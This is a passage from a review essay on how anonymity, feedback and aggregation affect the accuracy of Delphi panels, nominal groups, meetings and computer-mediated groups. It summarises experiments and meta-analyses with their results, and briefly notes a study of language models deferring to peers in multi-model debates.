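| Facts, Delphi | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Facts, discussion | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Forecasts, Delphi | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Forecasts, discussion | 0.13 | 0.16 |

The discussion groups' final forecasts were more accurate than the Delphi groups' because their initial forecasts were much more accurate. Discussion made their forecasts worse, while Delphi improved its groups' forecasts. The two formats used different questions, drawn at random from a list, so the discussion groups may have drawn easier ones. They had also practised in the Delphi sessions. On the fact questions, Delphi did better than discussion at the third round, but by the fifth its average error had risen back to 0.18,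 slightly worse than the discussion groups'. With only four groups in each format, the choice of round is enough to change which format does better.

Brockhoff's discussions are still valuable because the participants differed in rank. He asked them to introduce themselves by name, field, official position and years in banking, and some later cited their years of experience to settle an argument. In the largest group, two members voiced no opinion during the session and voted with the apparent majority. Dalkey worried about this kind of deference. People with more years in banking also tended to rate themselves as more expert on a question, but those who rated themselves highest were not reliably the most accurate. Brockhoff did not measure how much the deference reduced accuracy, and his notes on who spoke are brief impressions written after each session.

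### Delphi against the nominal group technique

In a nominal group, people estimate privately before and after talking, so comparing it with Delphi comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. Researchers who use nominal groups for numerical estimates often call the method estimate-talk-estimate.

The result most favourable to nominal groups came from a team that included Delbecq, who had helped to invent them. In 1973, Gustafson, Delbecq and two colleagues asked people to estimate the probability that someone of a given height or weight was a man or a woman. Nominal groups were more accurate than both Delphi groups and ordinary discussion groups. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, report that Delphi also did not improve on people working separately, and that second estimates after feedback were no better than the first and sometimes worse.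 They also describe the non-interacting participants as sitting face to face. If this included the Delphi groups, the procedure prevented conversation but did not hide who was on the panel.

*When oracles fail* (Fischer, 1981) compared four ways of combining individual forecasts expressed as probability distributions: statistical averaging, discussion until everyone agrees, Delphi, and estimate-talk-estimate. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports that Fischer found no difference in accuracy between the methods.

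Boje and Murnighan's experiment had 324 students and four problems, two adapted from Gustafson's. Groups of 3, 7 or 11 made three estimates of each answer. In the nominal groups, members introduced themselves and sat around a table. They silently wrote down an estimate and a reason, read out their estimates for the experimenter to write on a blackboard, discussed them briefly, and estimated again. In the Delphi groups, members sat behind opaque partitions while assistants copied out everyone's estimates and reasons and passed them around. A third set of students thought about the problems again alone, and the experimenters drew "groups" from them at random. The group's answer was always the mean of its members' estimates.

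| Problem | Correct answer | Nominal, first → third estimate | Delphi, first → third estimate | Alone, first → third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men among 100 people weighing 150 pounds | 81 | 73.8 → 74.5 | 74.0 → 78.6 | 73.2 → 73.0 |
| Men among 100 people 68 inches tall | 64 | 70.7 → 77.4 | 65.4 → 72.1 | 67.9 → 70.5 |
| Diameter of Jupiter, in miles | 86,800 | 154,000 → 198,600 | 95,990 → 173,100 | 119,600 → 136,600 |
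| Dollar bills that weigh one pound | 490 | 949 → 984 | 653 → 816 | 942 → 1,018 |

The Delphi groups and the people working alone made significantly smaller errors than the nominal groups. But the nominal groups were already further off on three of the four problems in their first estimates, which they made before hearing from each other, so Delphi feedback cannot have caused that initial gap. On Jupiter, the nominal groups started at 154,000 miles and the Delphi groups at 95,990. The feedback moved the Delphi groups away from the truth on three of the four problems, including Jupiter, where they went from about 11% too high to about twice the correct figure.

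Boje and Murnighan report that people working alone became more accurate over the three trials, but the means they print for the four problems do not show this. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions*, their 1982 paper on the experiment, concludes that pooled individual estimates were somewhat more accurate than those of either kind of group.

Participants became more confident as they went along, even in groups whose estimates were getting worse. In the Delphi groups, average confidence rose from 3.52 to 4.21 on a seven-point scale. In both formats, people tried to influence others by mentioning relevant experience, such as an astronomy course or a job handling money in a bank. The partitions hid the students' faces but not these claims to expertise. Boje and Murnighan suspected that the least accurate members might have had the most influence.

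A few extreme estimates may also account for some of the drift in the table, since the experimenters used the mean, whereas a Delphi panel at RAND would have reported the median.

The experiment in Seaver's *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978) is closer to what a panel on catastrophic risk does, because the participants gave probabilities. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, worked in each of five ways: no interaction, Delphi, a nominal group, a mixture of Delphi and nominal group, and discussion until they agreed. Each time they answered 20 questions with two possible answers and 20 about percentages. Seaver scored the probabilities with rules from the same family as the Brier score, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe.

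The type of interaction made little difference. The average of the probabilities people gave before interacting generally scored as well as the probabilities they gave afterwards. Interaction moved the groups' probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and made them less well calibrated. This happened with Delphi as well as with open discussion, so leaving answers unattributed did not prevent overconfidence.

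### The largest comparison

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people. Eleven groups met face to face, eleven were nominal groups, eleven used Delphi and eleven used a prediction market, in which people bet play money on the answers and the final price serves as the group's estimate. Each group estimated ten percentages. For example, they estimated the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. The experimenters paid extra for accuracy.

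People in the meetings had to agree on an answer. Those in the nominal groups made private estimates, talked, and made private estimates again, and Graefe and Armstrong took the median of the second estimates. The Delphi participants worked at computers separated by partitions. After the first round they saw every individual estimate, a range for each, any comments, and the mean, median and standard deviation. They then estimated once more, and the median was again the group's answer.

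The average error was 5.62 percentage points for Delphi, 5.92 for nominal groups, 7.07 for prediction markets and 7.21 for meetings. These differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none. Nominal groups were significantly more accurate than meetings on one question and significantly less accurate on another. With eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of a percentage point or so. Before the experiment, eight experts gave Graefe and Armstrong their predictions, and none expected meetings to be more accurate than any of the other three methods.

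Participants' opinions of the methods were a poor guide to accuracy. They rated nominal groups most favourably on almost everything and Delphi lower than meetings on most aspects of the process. However, Delphi participants felt freer to take part than people in meetings did and were the most confident in their group's answers, and both exceptions matter for anonymity. Graefe and Armstrong suggest that people in the meetings may have felt some pressure, even though nobody had authority over anyone else.

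### What the tallies count

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments published up to then. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary interacting groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Some studies compared Delphi with statistical groups, whose members never interact and whose estimates a researcher averages. Delphi groups were more accurate in twelve of these comparisons, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures, such as nominal groups.

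People who recommend Delphi often quote the five-to-one score. It rests on few studies. Graefe and Armstrong left out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which reduced the score to three to one, still with two ties. If Delphi and meetings were equally accurate, a split of at least five to one in either direction would happen by chance about 22% of the time, and one of at least three to one more than 60% of the time. Such a count also gives a study with ten participants the same weight as one with two hundred.

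The twelve-to-two score is much harder to attribute to luck, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The results of RAND's main series of experiments fit that score well. Across eleven groups of students, Dalkey compared the median answer before and after a round of feedback on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. No group's median got worse more often than it got better.

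But this best-supported advantage of Delphi cannot come from anonymity. Members of a statistical group never see one another's answers, so they, like Delphi panelists, face no pressure from named colleagues. Delphi adds feedback and a chance to answer again, so the twelve-to-two result is evidence that those two features together help. It does not show whether feedback with names attached would help more or less.

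The score also does not show that every kind of feedback helps. RAND often asked panelists with extreme answers for their reasons and passed these on to the panel. When Dalkey tested this against a control group, adding reasons did not make the answers more accurate. The participants were students answering questions about almanac facts, and they may have had few good reasons to offer. Experts with different evidence might gain more from exchanging it.

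### Sackman's case against Delphi

By the early 1970s, organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies, and RAND, which had invented the method, commissioned a critique of it. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) examined about 150 of the studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments established its validity.

Most of the critique concerns how people ran Delphi studies. Sackman judged them by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and found vague questions, snap answers to complicated issues, and no systematic way of choosing experts. He also cited considerable evidence that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. Organisers could fix many of these faults without changing the method. For example, they could make a question about starfish less vague by specifying a reef, a year and a unit of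 measurement.

Two of his objections are more fundamental. One is that the agreement Delphi produces is "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". On this view, panelists move towards the median because the facilitator shows it to them, and the organisers then present the narrower spread as a finding. Dalkey's own data give this some support. He concluded that the answers in his experiments had converged too much, because the spread shrank by more than the improvement in accuracy justified. Anonymity does not prevent this, because the median itself influences panelists.

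Sackman's other fundamental objection is that nobody can trust Delphi forecasts until researchers check them against events. Dalkey could answer that he had scored thousands of estimates against known facts. This only partly meets the objection, because a method can work on almanac facts and fail on forecasts, and Brockhoff's results suggest that accuracy on one does not reliably go with accuracy on the other. The objection is strongest for forecasts about the distant future, which nobody can check yet.

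The recommendation to abandon Delphi does not follow from this. Sackman acknowledged that he had not systematically compared Delphi with other forecasting methods, and he described the claim that most Delphi results are unreliable as suggested but not proven. An organisation that gives up Delphi still needs estimates, and if it holds a meeting instead, it faces the same problems of vague questions and forecasts that can't be checked. In experiments using questions with known answers, meetings have done no better overall than Delphi.

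Rowe and Wright criticised the experiments from the opposite direction, arguing that the typical laboratory Delphi is a poor copy of the original method because students answer general-knowledge questions and see little more than a few statistics. They argued that a properly run panel of experts might do better. They may be right, but defenders of meetings can make the same argument, because a committee of students who met an hour ago is also a poor substitute for a committee of experts.

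### Why these experiments don't isolate anonymity

Dalkey listed three features of Delphi: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) adds repeated estimates as a fourth. If an experiment only compares Delphi as a whole with a meeting, researchers cannot tell how much each feature contributed to the result. Armstrong (1999), introducing Rowe and Wright's review, likewise complained that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the relevant conditions, so readers could not easily tell which aspects of Delphi were related to accuracy.

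The main comparisons differed in at least these respects, besides whether people could see who said what:

| Comparison | Exchange of arguments | Estimates by each person | How the group got its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalkey: Delphi and meeting | Written reasons on some rounds; scripted discussion | Four; none required before the group answer | Median; consensus |
| Brockhoff: Delphi and meeting | Typed reasons from people outside the quartiles; open discussion | Five; one before discussion | Median; unanimous answer |
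| Graefe and Armstrong: Delphi and meeting | Optional written comments; open discussion | Two; none required before the group answer | Median; agreed answer |
| Graefe and Armstrong: Delphi and nominal group | Optional written comments; open discussion | Two; two | Median; median |
| Boje and Murnighan: Delphi and nominal group | One written reason per round; brief discussion | Three; three | Mean; mean |

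The way a group combines its members' answers could make Delphi and meetings produce different results even if anonymity had no effect. Suppose five people estimate a figure at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60. Their median is 12 whether or not they know each other's names. If they have to agree on one number, they may well choose a higher one to satisfy the person who said 60. A facilitator could prevent that by letting them talk with their names known and then taking the median of their separate answers.

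Comparisons between Delphi and nominal groups come closest to a fair test of anonymity, because both formats use private estimates and can use the same number of rounds and the same average. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, the gap between Delphi and nominal groups was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 between Delphi and meetings. The small gap doesn't establish that Delphi's advantage comes mostly from private estimates and a median rather than from hiding names, because the nominal groups also talked, and talking could have opposite effects. If hearing a good argument improves a group's estimate by one point and seeing who made it worsens the estimate by one point, the two effects cancel out. An experimenter who changes both at once will find no difference, even though removing the names and keeping the arguments would have helped.

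Prediction markets provide another reason not to credit anonymity alone. Graefe and Armstrong's traders did not know who was behind a trade, so they were as free from social pressure as the Delphi participants. But their average error was close to that of the meetings, and on three questions they were significantly worse. Anonymity evidently did not make up for the format, which the traders found difficult and which showed them a price but did not let them explain their reasons.

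Anonymity also had little chance to matter in most of these experiments, because the participants were students who had just met, with no boss in the room and no reputation in the field to protect. Graefe and Armstrong say that this favoured the meetings, and that they would expect meetings to do worse in a realistic hierarchy. The small differences in student groups therefore do not show that anonymity would matter little on a panel that includes a famous expert. Brockhoff's bankers did have ranks, but his discussion groups also had to reach unanimity and answered different questions from the Delphi groups.

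People who know little about one another may still learn something useful by meeting. Collins's *Improving deliberation* describes an experiment by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which some small groups of students discussed a question and then chose one member, whom Sniezek called the dictator, to make the final estimate. This reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 2.3% for Delphi and 0.8% for groups that had to reach a consensus. The groups seem to have been good at spotting their most accurate member, which required knowing who gave which answer.

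The chosen members then lost part of the gain by moving their estimates toward the group's average after the discussion. Their final errors were on average 8.5% higher than their first ones. The face-to-face format thus helped people find out who knew most, but it also led that person to give a worse answer. To keep the benefit without the loss, a facilitator could let panelists see one another's names while they decide whose judgment to trust, and then use the estimate the chosen person had written down beforehand.

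## Experiments that change only whether people are named

From the late 1980s, researchers could use software to test anonymity by itself. In a group decision support system, people type into linked computers instead of speaking, and the organiser can show or hide the author's name beside each comment while keeping everything else the same. In these experiments, anonymous groups wrote and criticised more than identified groups but did not reach better decisions. In a related set of online experiments, anonymity slightly increased conformity to group norms. Most of the participants were students producing ideas or opinions, so the results apply only loosely to experts estimating probabilities.

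### How the software isolates names

In a typical session, members sit at terminals in one large room. They type proposals and comments, which appear on everyone's screens or on a shared display, and at the end they may rank the proposals or vote. Everyone can type at the same time, so nobody has to wait for a talkative colleague to finish. Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, point out that this advantage exists whether or not the program shows names.

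Comparing these computer systems with ordinary meetings does not isolate the effect of anonymity, and comparing Delphi with meetings has the same problem. Members of the computer groups also typed instead of talking and followed a structured agenda. Comparing two groups on the same system, one with names on the screen and one without, rules out most other explanations for a difference between them.

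Anonymity in these experiments usually meant that responses were unattributed, and members could often see one another across the room. This arrangement is closer to IDEA, or to the vote in a nominal group, than to a Delphi panel with hidden membership.

### Two experiments on brainstorming

In *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, Jessup, Connolly and Galegher (1990) divided 80 business students into 20 groups and asked them to suggest solutions to a campus parking shortage. The system showed who had written each comment in some groups but not in others. Members of the anonymous groups wrote more comments, were more critical and probing, and were more likely to build on other people's ideas.

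It is less clear that anonymous groups had more ideas. Sylvester (2000), in *Influence of Anonymity in a Group Problem-Solving Environment*, summarises the experiment as showing that anonymous groups produced more solutions. But when Postmes and Lea converted its results into correlations, they found that anonymity correlated strongly with the total number of comments (0.66) and hardly at all with the number of original solutions (−0.05). On those figures, the anonymous groups made more comments but produced roughly the same number of original solutions.

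*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, 1990) reports an experiment with 72 business students in 23 groups. In each group, an accomplice of the experimenters typed either supportive or critical comments about the others' ideas. The experimenters showed names in half of the conditions.

Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the most original solutions and the most comments. Identified groups with a supportive accomplice produced the fewest of both, but were the most satisfied and thought themselves the most effective. The average quality and rarity of solutions did not differ between the conditions. With only about six groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality.

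This result favours anonymity in brainstorming. If there are more ideas and their average quality is the same, the organiser probably has more good ones to choose from and can discard the rest. A panel that estimates a probability doesn't benefit in the same way, because each panelist gives one number and the facilitator combines them all. Extra comments help such a panel only if they improve somebody's estimate.

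### Unnamed authors and unnamed audiences

*Effects of source and participant anonymity and difference in initial opinions* (1998) reports a laboratory experiment that treated two kinds of anonymity as separate conditions. Source anonymity hides who wrote a comment, and participant anonymity hides who is in the group. In expert panels, these correspond to unattributed answers and hidden membership. With source anonymity alone, people may know exactly who will read their unsigned comments.

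The effects on participation, satisfaction and agreement after the discussion depended on the kind and degree of anonymity, and on whether people started with similar opinions. A result about unsigned comments may therefore not hold for hidden membership, and a result from a group that already agreed may not hold for a divided one.

The experiment also casts doubt on the usual explanation that anonymous people contribute more because they feel less inhibited, since differences in inhibition did not account for the effect of anonymity on participation. A partial explanation was that anonymity shifted people's attention from one another to the task. Hiding names would have this benefit even in a group where nobody fears disapproval.

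The physical presence of an audience may matter too. In *Decision Making in an Automated Environment*, Jessup and Tansik had 20 groups of four generate ideas, with or without names, and either in one room or apart. Members of anonymous groups made more critical remarks than members of identified groups when they sat together, but fewer when they were apart. This result is based on only about five groups in each condition.

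Members also work around anonymity. McLeod (2000), in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making*, compared anonymous and identified groups that had to reach agreement. She argues that anonymity takes away some tools of persuasion and makes a discussion harder to coordinate. Members of the anonymous groups compensated by writing more persuasive messages, spending more effort on managing the discussion and inventing ways to label one another. Anonymity had no significant effect on how many groups reached consensus. Four groups in Sylvester's experiment also started labelling themselves because members wanted to know who was speaking, so he had to change the instructions to stop later groups from doing so.

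Members may also try to guess who wrote a comment, and a wrong guess can do harm. For example, a panelist who wrongly attributes a weak argument to a famous colleague may accept it out of deference.

### Twelve investigations together

Postmes and Lea searched for every experiment that varied anonymity in a group decision support system. They found 12 independent studies, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups, and ran a separate meta-analysis for each of six outcomes. They expressed each result as a correlation, which is positive if anonymous groups scored higher than identified ones. By the usual convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

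| Outcome | Investigations | Groups | Average correlation with anonymity | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original solutions | 10 | 298 | 0.12 | No |
| Decision quality | 8 | 220 | −0.02 | No |
| Satisfaction | 7 | 223 | −0.01 | No |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | 3 | 65 | −0.28 | Yes |
| Total number of statements | 9 | 197 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Number of critical remarks | 6 | 160 | 0.51 | Yes |

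If half the groups are anonymous and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 72% of anonymous groups make more critical remarks than the median group, compared with 28% of identified groups. The figures are about 57% and 43% for the total number of statements, and practically equal for decision quality.

The result for decision quality matters most for expert panels. The eight correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.16, which is no more variation than chance would produce, and the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −0.14 to 0.12. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but not with a large effect of either kind, at least in groups like these. The measure of quality also varied. It was a rating of members' suggestions in two of the investigations and of a written report in another.

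Earlier reviewers had concluded that anonymity generally helped. According to Postmes and Lea, those reviewers had relied on subjective readings of the literature or on counts of significant results, and had emphasised different outcomes. A reviewer who looks mainly at the number of comments will view anonymity more favourably than one who looks at decisions. Postmes had helped to develop the SIDE model, according to which anonymity can strengthen group influence, and he and Lea predicted that they would find no simple benefit. That expectation may be a reason for some caution, but the paper's appendix gives the figures for each investigation, and they also clearly show no effect on quality.

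The negative result for perceived effectiveness is much less reliable. It comes from three investigations, and although the test was significant, the confidence interval in the same table (−0.81 to 0.26) includes zero.

The large increase in criticism also varied widely between studies. Postmes and Lea found it mainly where members of the identified groups had met or could see one another. The average correlation was 0.68 in those settings and 0.19, not reliably different from zero, in the others. This is hard to reconcile with the older theory of anonymous crowds, because the most critical people were only partly anonymous.

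The studies also didn't record what members were criticising, and Postmes and Lea suspect that some were complaining about the system itself. In three of the studies, members rated the system's effectiveness, and the groups that made the most critical remarks gave it the lowest ratings, with a correlation of −0.97. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, but if Postmes and Lea are right, counting critical remarks exaggerates how closely anonymous groups examined one another's ideas.

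Earlier reviews had found that groups using decision support software made better decisions than groups without it. Because naming participants made no difference to quality in the meta-analysis, Postmes and Lea conclude that the improvement probably came from something else, such as the structured procedure or the chance for everyone to type at once. Delphi's advantage over meetings might also come from features other than anonymity, but experiments on brainstorming software cannot show that it does.

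### A task with a right answer

Sylvester, a captain in the US Air Force, ran an experiment that is closer to an expert panel than brainstorming is. It had 68 groups of four, mostly junior officers on a training course. Each person first ranked 15 items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the Moon. The group then discussed the problem for 15 minutes, and everyone voted privately on a new ranking. The experimenters combined the votes and, if anyone was unhappy with the result, allowed five more minutes of discussion and another vote. Sylvester could measure each group's error by comparing its ranking with NASA's, which served as the correct answer.

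Three of the four conditions used the same software and differed only in what it revealed:

| Condition | What members could see | Groups | Average distance from the correct ranking (lower is better) | Average improvement on members' first rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled | Comments only | 16 | 30.9 | 31% |
| Colour labels | Which comments came from the same person, but not who that was | 18 | 28.6 | 48% |
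| Colour labels and signs | Who wrote each comment, from a coloured sign on each monitor | 18 | 28.9 | 55% |
| Face to face | Who said what | 16 | 27.8 | 61% |

Sylvester had predicted that more anonymity would improve decisions. The fully anonymous groups instead had the worst average score, although the differences were not statistically significant. The anonymous groups also improved significantly less on their members' first rankings than groups with signs did. Nine of the 16 unlabelled groups produced a worse ranking than their best member did, compared with 5 of the 18 groups with signs.

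These results probably make anonymity look worse than it was. Sylvester counted each participant as a separate observation in the statistical tests, but the four members of a group shared one final ranking, so there was much less independent evidence than the number of participants suggests. Groups whose members start with poor rankings also have more room to improve, and each group ranked only one set of items, once. The safest conclusion is that hiding authors did not improve accuracy.

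The officers' answers to a questionnaire suggest why there may have been little to gain from anonymity. Sylvester asked whether anyone had tried to intimidate or dominate the others, and whether people had felt pressure to conform. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was about 2.2 in all four conditions, including the face-to-face one. The participants ranged from cadet to lieutenant colonel, but most came from the same basic course and were probably close in rank, so there may have been little deference for anonymity to remove.

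The colour labels are relevant to IDEA's code names. The colour-only groups had no signs linking colours to faces. Yet when Sylvester asked whether members could recognise who had written the comments, those groups averaged 5.1 out of 7, much closer to the groups with signs (5.7) than to the unlabelled groups (3.8). Some people may have understood "recognise" to mean recognising a colour. Even so, a stable code lets readers connect everything one person has said and form a view of that person, and the person knows this.

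It is uncertain whether people behave differently when labels distinguish them without naming them. Postmes and Lea describe an experiment by Cooper and colleagues, with 240 people in 60 groups, in which the "identified" groups saw only the number of the terminal each comment came from. Groups that didn't see the numbers produced more ideas (a correlation of 0.37), which suggests that people may hold back when others can tell them apart, even without names. In Sylvester's experiment, however, people with colour labels contributed slightly more comments on average than those without (26.5 and 23.0), but the difference was not significant.

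### Conformity to group norms online

*The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) examined whether hiding names reduces conformity, which is a different question from whether it improves decisions. It combined 23 correlations from 13 journal articles, with a total sample of 2,042. On average, anonymous people conformed slightly more than identifiable people (correlation 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 56% of anonymous people and 44% of identifiable people would be in the more conformist half.

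The average hides a great deal of variation. The individual correlations ran from −0.41 to 0.76, and chance differences between samples could explain only about a quarter of the spread. The highest came from the experiment by Postmes and colleagues in which anonymous students followed a theme of efficiency or helpfulness when they discussed an overcrowded hospital. Huang and Li tried to explain the rest by sorting the studies according to what they had hidden:

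| What the anonymous participants lacked | Correlations | Average correlation with conformity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures or video of the others | 13 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| The others' presence in the same room | 4 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Personal information about the others | 6 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

Only the absence of pictures had a clear effect. This weakens the case for applying the overall figure to Delphi, because an organiser who puts names on a feedback sheet doesn't usually add photographs. Personal information sounds more like what such a panel would reveal, and its correlation was close to zero. But that category isn't a good match either, because it can include details that give panellists no reason to defer to each other's judgement. In one of the experiments, participants told each other their age, subject of study, hobby and favourite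 colour, but not their identities.

The correlation was also higher where participants knew of another group, averaging 0.22 compared with 0.10 where they did not. This fits the SIDE account and suggests that a facilitator should be wary of telling an anonymous panel of economists what a panel of engineers has said.

Even the theory's supporters have found the opposite pattern in some groups. Huang and Li describe an experiment by Postmes and others in which anonymity increased conformity when the group's identity came from a category members already shared, but reduced it when the identity grew out of members' own contributions. A panel of toxicologists who have never met may therefore react differently to anonymity than a committee that has worked together for years.

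The meta-analysis was also limited to peer-reviewed articles in English, so its average is too high if journals were more willing to publish positive results. Most of the experiments tested SIDE, so the researchers had often taken care to make participants think of themselves as a group, which an ordinary panel may not do.

Conformity in these studies meant moving toward a group's norm, not following a senior person. If hiding names makes people conform more to the norm but defer less to rank, these experiments would detect only the first effect. They are still evidence against the claim that anonymity always makes people more independent.

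### From comments to probabilities

Among expert panels, the discussion stage of IDEA most resembles these experiments, because panelists exchange comments and try to find out why their estimates differ. More criticism could help there, since a blunt question from an anonymous colleague might catch a mistake like the stray 60 in the Great Barrier Reef exercise sooner. The best-supported effect of anonymity is that comments become more numerous and more critical, which can't happen in a Delphi panel that circulates only a median and quartiles.

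The way researchers scored the groups is a bigger difference. Brainstorming studies mostly counted ideas, and the norm experiments measured how far opinions shifted toward a theme or a majority. Neither measure shows whether 5% is a better probability estimate than 15%. Even Sylvester's groups, whose task had a right answer, produced a ranking rather than probabilities.

As in the comparisons of Delphi with meetings, the participants had less to lose than experts do. In the studies that Postmes and Lea reviewed, experimenters had put most of the groups together for a session of no more than 30 or 40 minutes. These experiments would understate the value of anonymity if it matters mainly because it protects people from powerful colleagues, and would understate its harm if it matters mainly because it hides who knows most, since strangers know little about each other's expertise anyway.

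The communication researcher Stephen Rains reported in 2007 that people in computer-mediated groups found anonymous sources less credible than identified ones. On a panel where every rationale is unsigned, this could lead panelists to discount all their colleagues' reasons equally and stay closer to their own first answers. Since people already tend to give advice too little weight, that would slow both the correction and the spread of errors. A facilitator could reduce the problem by asking for sources and data that readers can check.

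### Hiding speakers from language models

Computer scientists have tried something similar with AI systems, though their results are evidence about language models, not people. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which several models answer a question, see one another's answers and respond, after which a program combines the results. They measured how much a model's next answer depended on whether an earlier answer was labeled as a peer's or as the model's own. Across several models and sets of test questions, models deferred too much to peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own answers. The remedy was to remove the labels, so that a model could not tell its own earlier answer from a peer's. A facilitator cannot do this with human panelists, because they remember what they wrote. Human panelists also tend to have the opposite bias,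 holding too firmly to their own answers.

### No direct test within Delphi

No published experiment appears to have given one set of Delphi panelists feedback with names and another set the same feedback without them. A facilitator could run this test simply by adding a column of names to the feedback sheet for a random half of the panels and keeping the questions, the rounds and the use of the median the same. Researchers may not have tried it because most of them treat anonymity as part of the definition of a Delphi, so they see a version with names as a different method rather than a comparison group.

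The nearest substitutes for such an experiment each lack something important. Sylvester's groups voted privately on a problem with a known answer, but they also held a discussion, and their members differed little in status. Deutsch and Gerard's students, some separated by partitions and some not, judged lines that they could have judged correctly alone. Neither experiment included a member whom the others knew to have a reputation on the question.

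## How panelists change their answers in anonymous rounds

Panelists in anonymous rounds can still see where most of the panel stands, and many move toward that position without knowing who holds it. Others change their answers only because they have had time to think again. Researchers have recorded both kinds of change in anonymous panels and in experiments that imitate them. Whether the changes make estimates more accurate depends on which panelists change their answers and what the facilitator shows them.

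### Following an unnamed majority

In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) tightly limited how people could influence one another. Fifty-two students answered five questions ten times each, choosing between a right answer, a wrong answer and "I am not sure". Between attempts, the students saw how others in their network had answered, but they weren't told who those people were and could not talk to them. A right answer earned ten tokens, "not sure" earned six and a wrong answer earned none, so committing to an answer made sense only for students who were at least 60% sure of it.

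The students still influenced one another substantially, even on logic puzzles that each of them could have solved alone. The outcome depended heavily on how tricky the question was, meaning how many students began with a confident wrong answer. One question was a version of the puzzle that asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. On tricky questions, seeing other people's answers made the errors worse. An expert panel would face the same danger if most of the field shared a mistaken assumption. The experiment was small, and the team chose some questions because they were tricky, so it shows that anonymous groups can settle on a wrong answer but not how often they do.

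In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) measured how far professionals moved toward their group's median when they rated statements a second time. They asked 346 British clinicians in 20 groups to rate 64 statements about treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome on a scale from 1 to 9. Four groups worked entirely by post, while the other sixteen met to discuss the statements and then rated them again in private. Everyone saw their own first ratings and the spread of the group's. The clinicians' second ratings moved about 30% of the way from their first ratings to the group's median, whether they had started above or below it, compared with the 40% assumed in the drug example.

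That figure probably overstates how much the clinicians influenced one another. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one the next time, even without feedback. If ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.7 and were equally spread out, this tendency alone would move them back toward the mean by an average of 0.3 points for every point they started away from it. Such random variation does not narrow the spread of answers, so a narrower spread is better evidence of influence. In the experiment reported in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, students who answered 16 factual questions twice on their own did not consistently converge, while those who saw their group's estimates and discussed them online for 90 seconds converged on more than 80% of the questions.

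Convergence on the median can't improve the median. If an odd number of panelists each move part of the way toward it, nobody crosses it, so it doesn't change, however unevenly they move. A panel that reports its median therefore becomes more accurate only if some panelists do something else, such as changing their minds because of a new fact. Some of the students in RAND's experiments evidently did, since their median often changed after feedback. The mean, however, can improve even if everyone moves only toward the median, provided that the people furthest from the truth move the most.

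### Thinking again without feedback

Some of the improvement that people credit to feedback may come from answering twice. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright had groups forecast economic and political events under three procedures. Participants received statistical feedback in the first, received reasons in the second, and simply answered again in the third. Accuracy rose in all three. So part of Delphi's lead over statistical groups, whose members may have answered only once, could come from the second attempt. To measure what feedback adds, an experimenter has to compare it with a second answer given without feedback.

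In an experiment by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, students who answered 16 questions twice on their own were not significantly more accurate the second time on any question, even though they were paid for accuracy. Among students who discussed the questions, second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16. The type of question may explain why the result for students working alone differs from Rowe and Wright's. Someone forecasting an election can think of a consideration they missed, but someone who doesn't know how much of the United States is in Texas has little to reconsider.

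Researchers also disagree about how much statistical feedback adds. In 2011, Lorenz and others reported that people who saw other participants' estimates over five rounds were no more accurate than people who received no new information. Gürçay and her colleagues suspected that people needed to hear reasons as well as numbers, and designed their experiment in response. But they also cite Rowe, Wright and McColl's *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005) as finding that either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with no feedback. That study examined majority influence, expertise and confidence, which are the main candidates for explaining why feedback helps some groups and not others.

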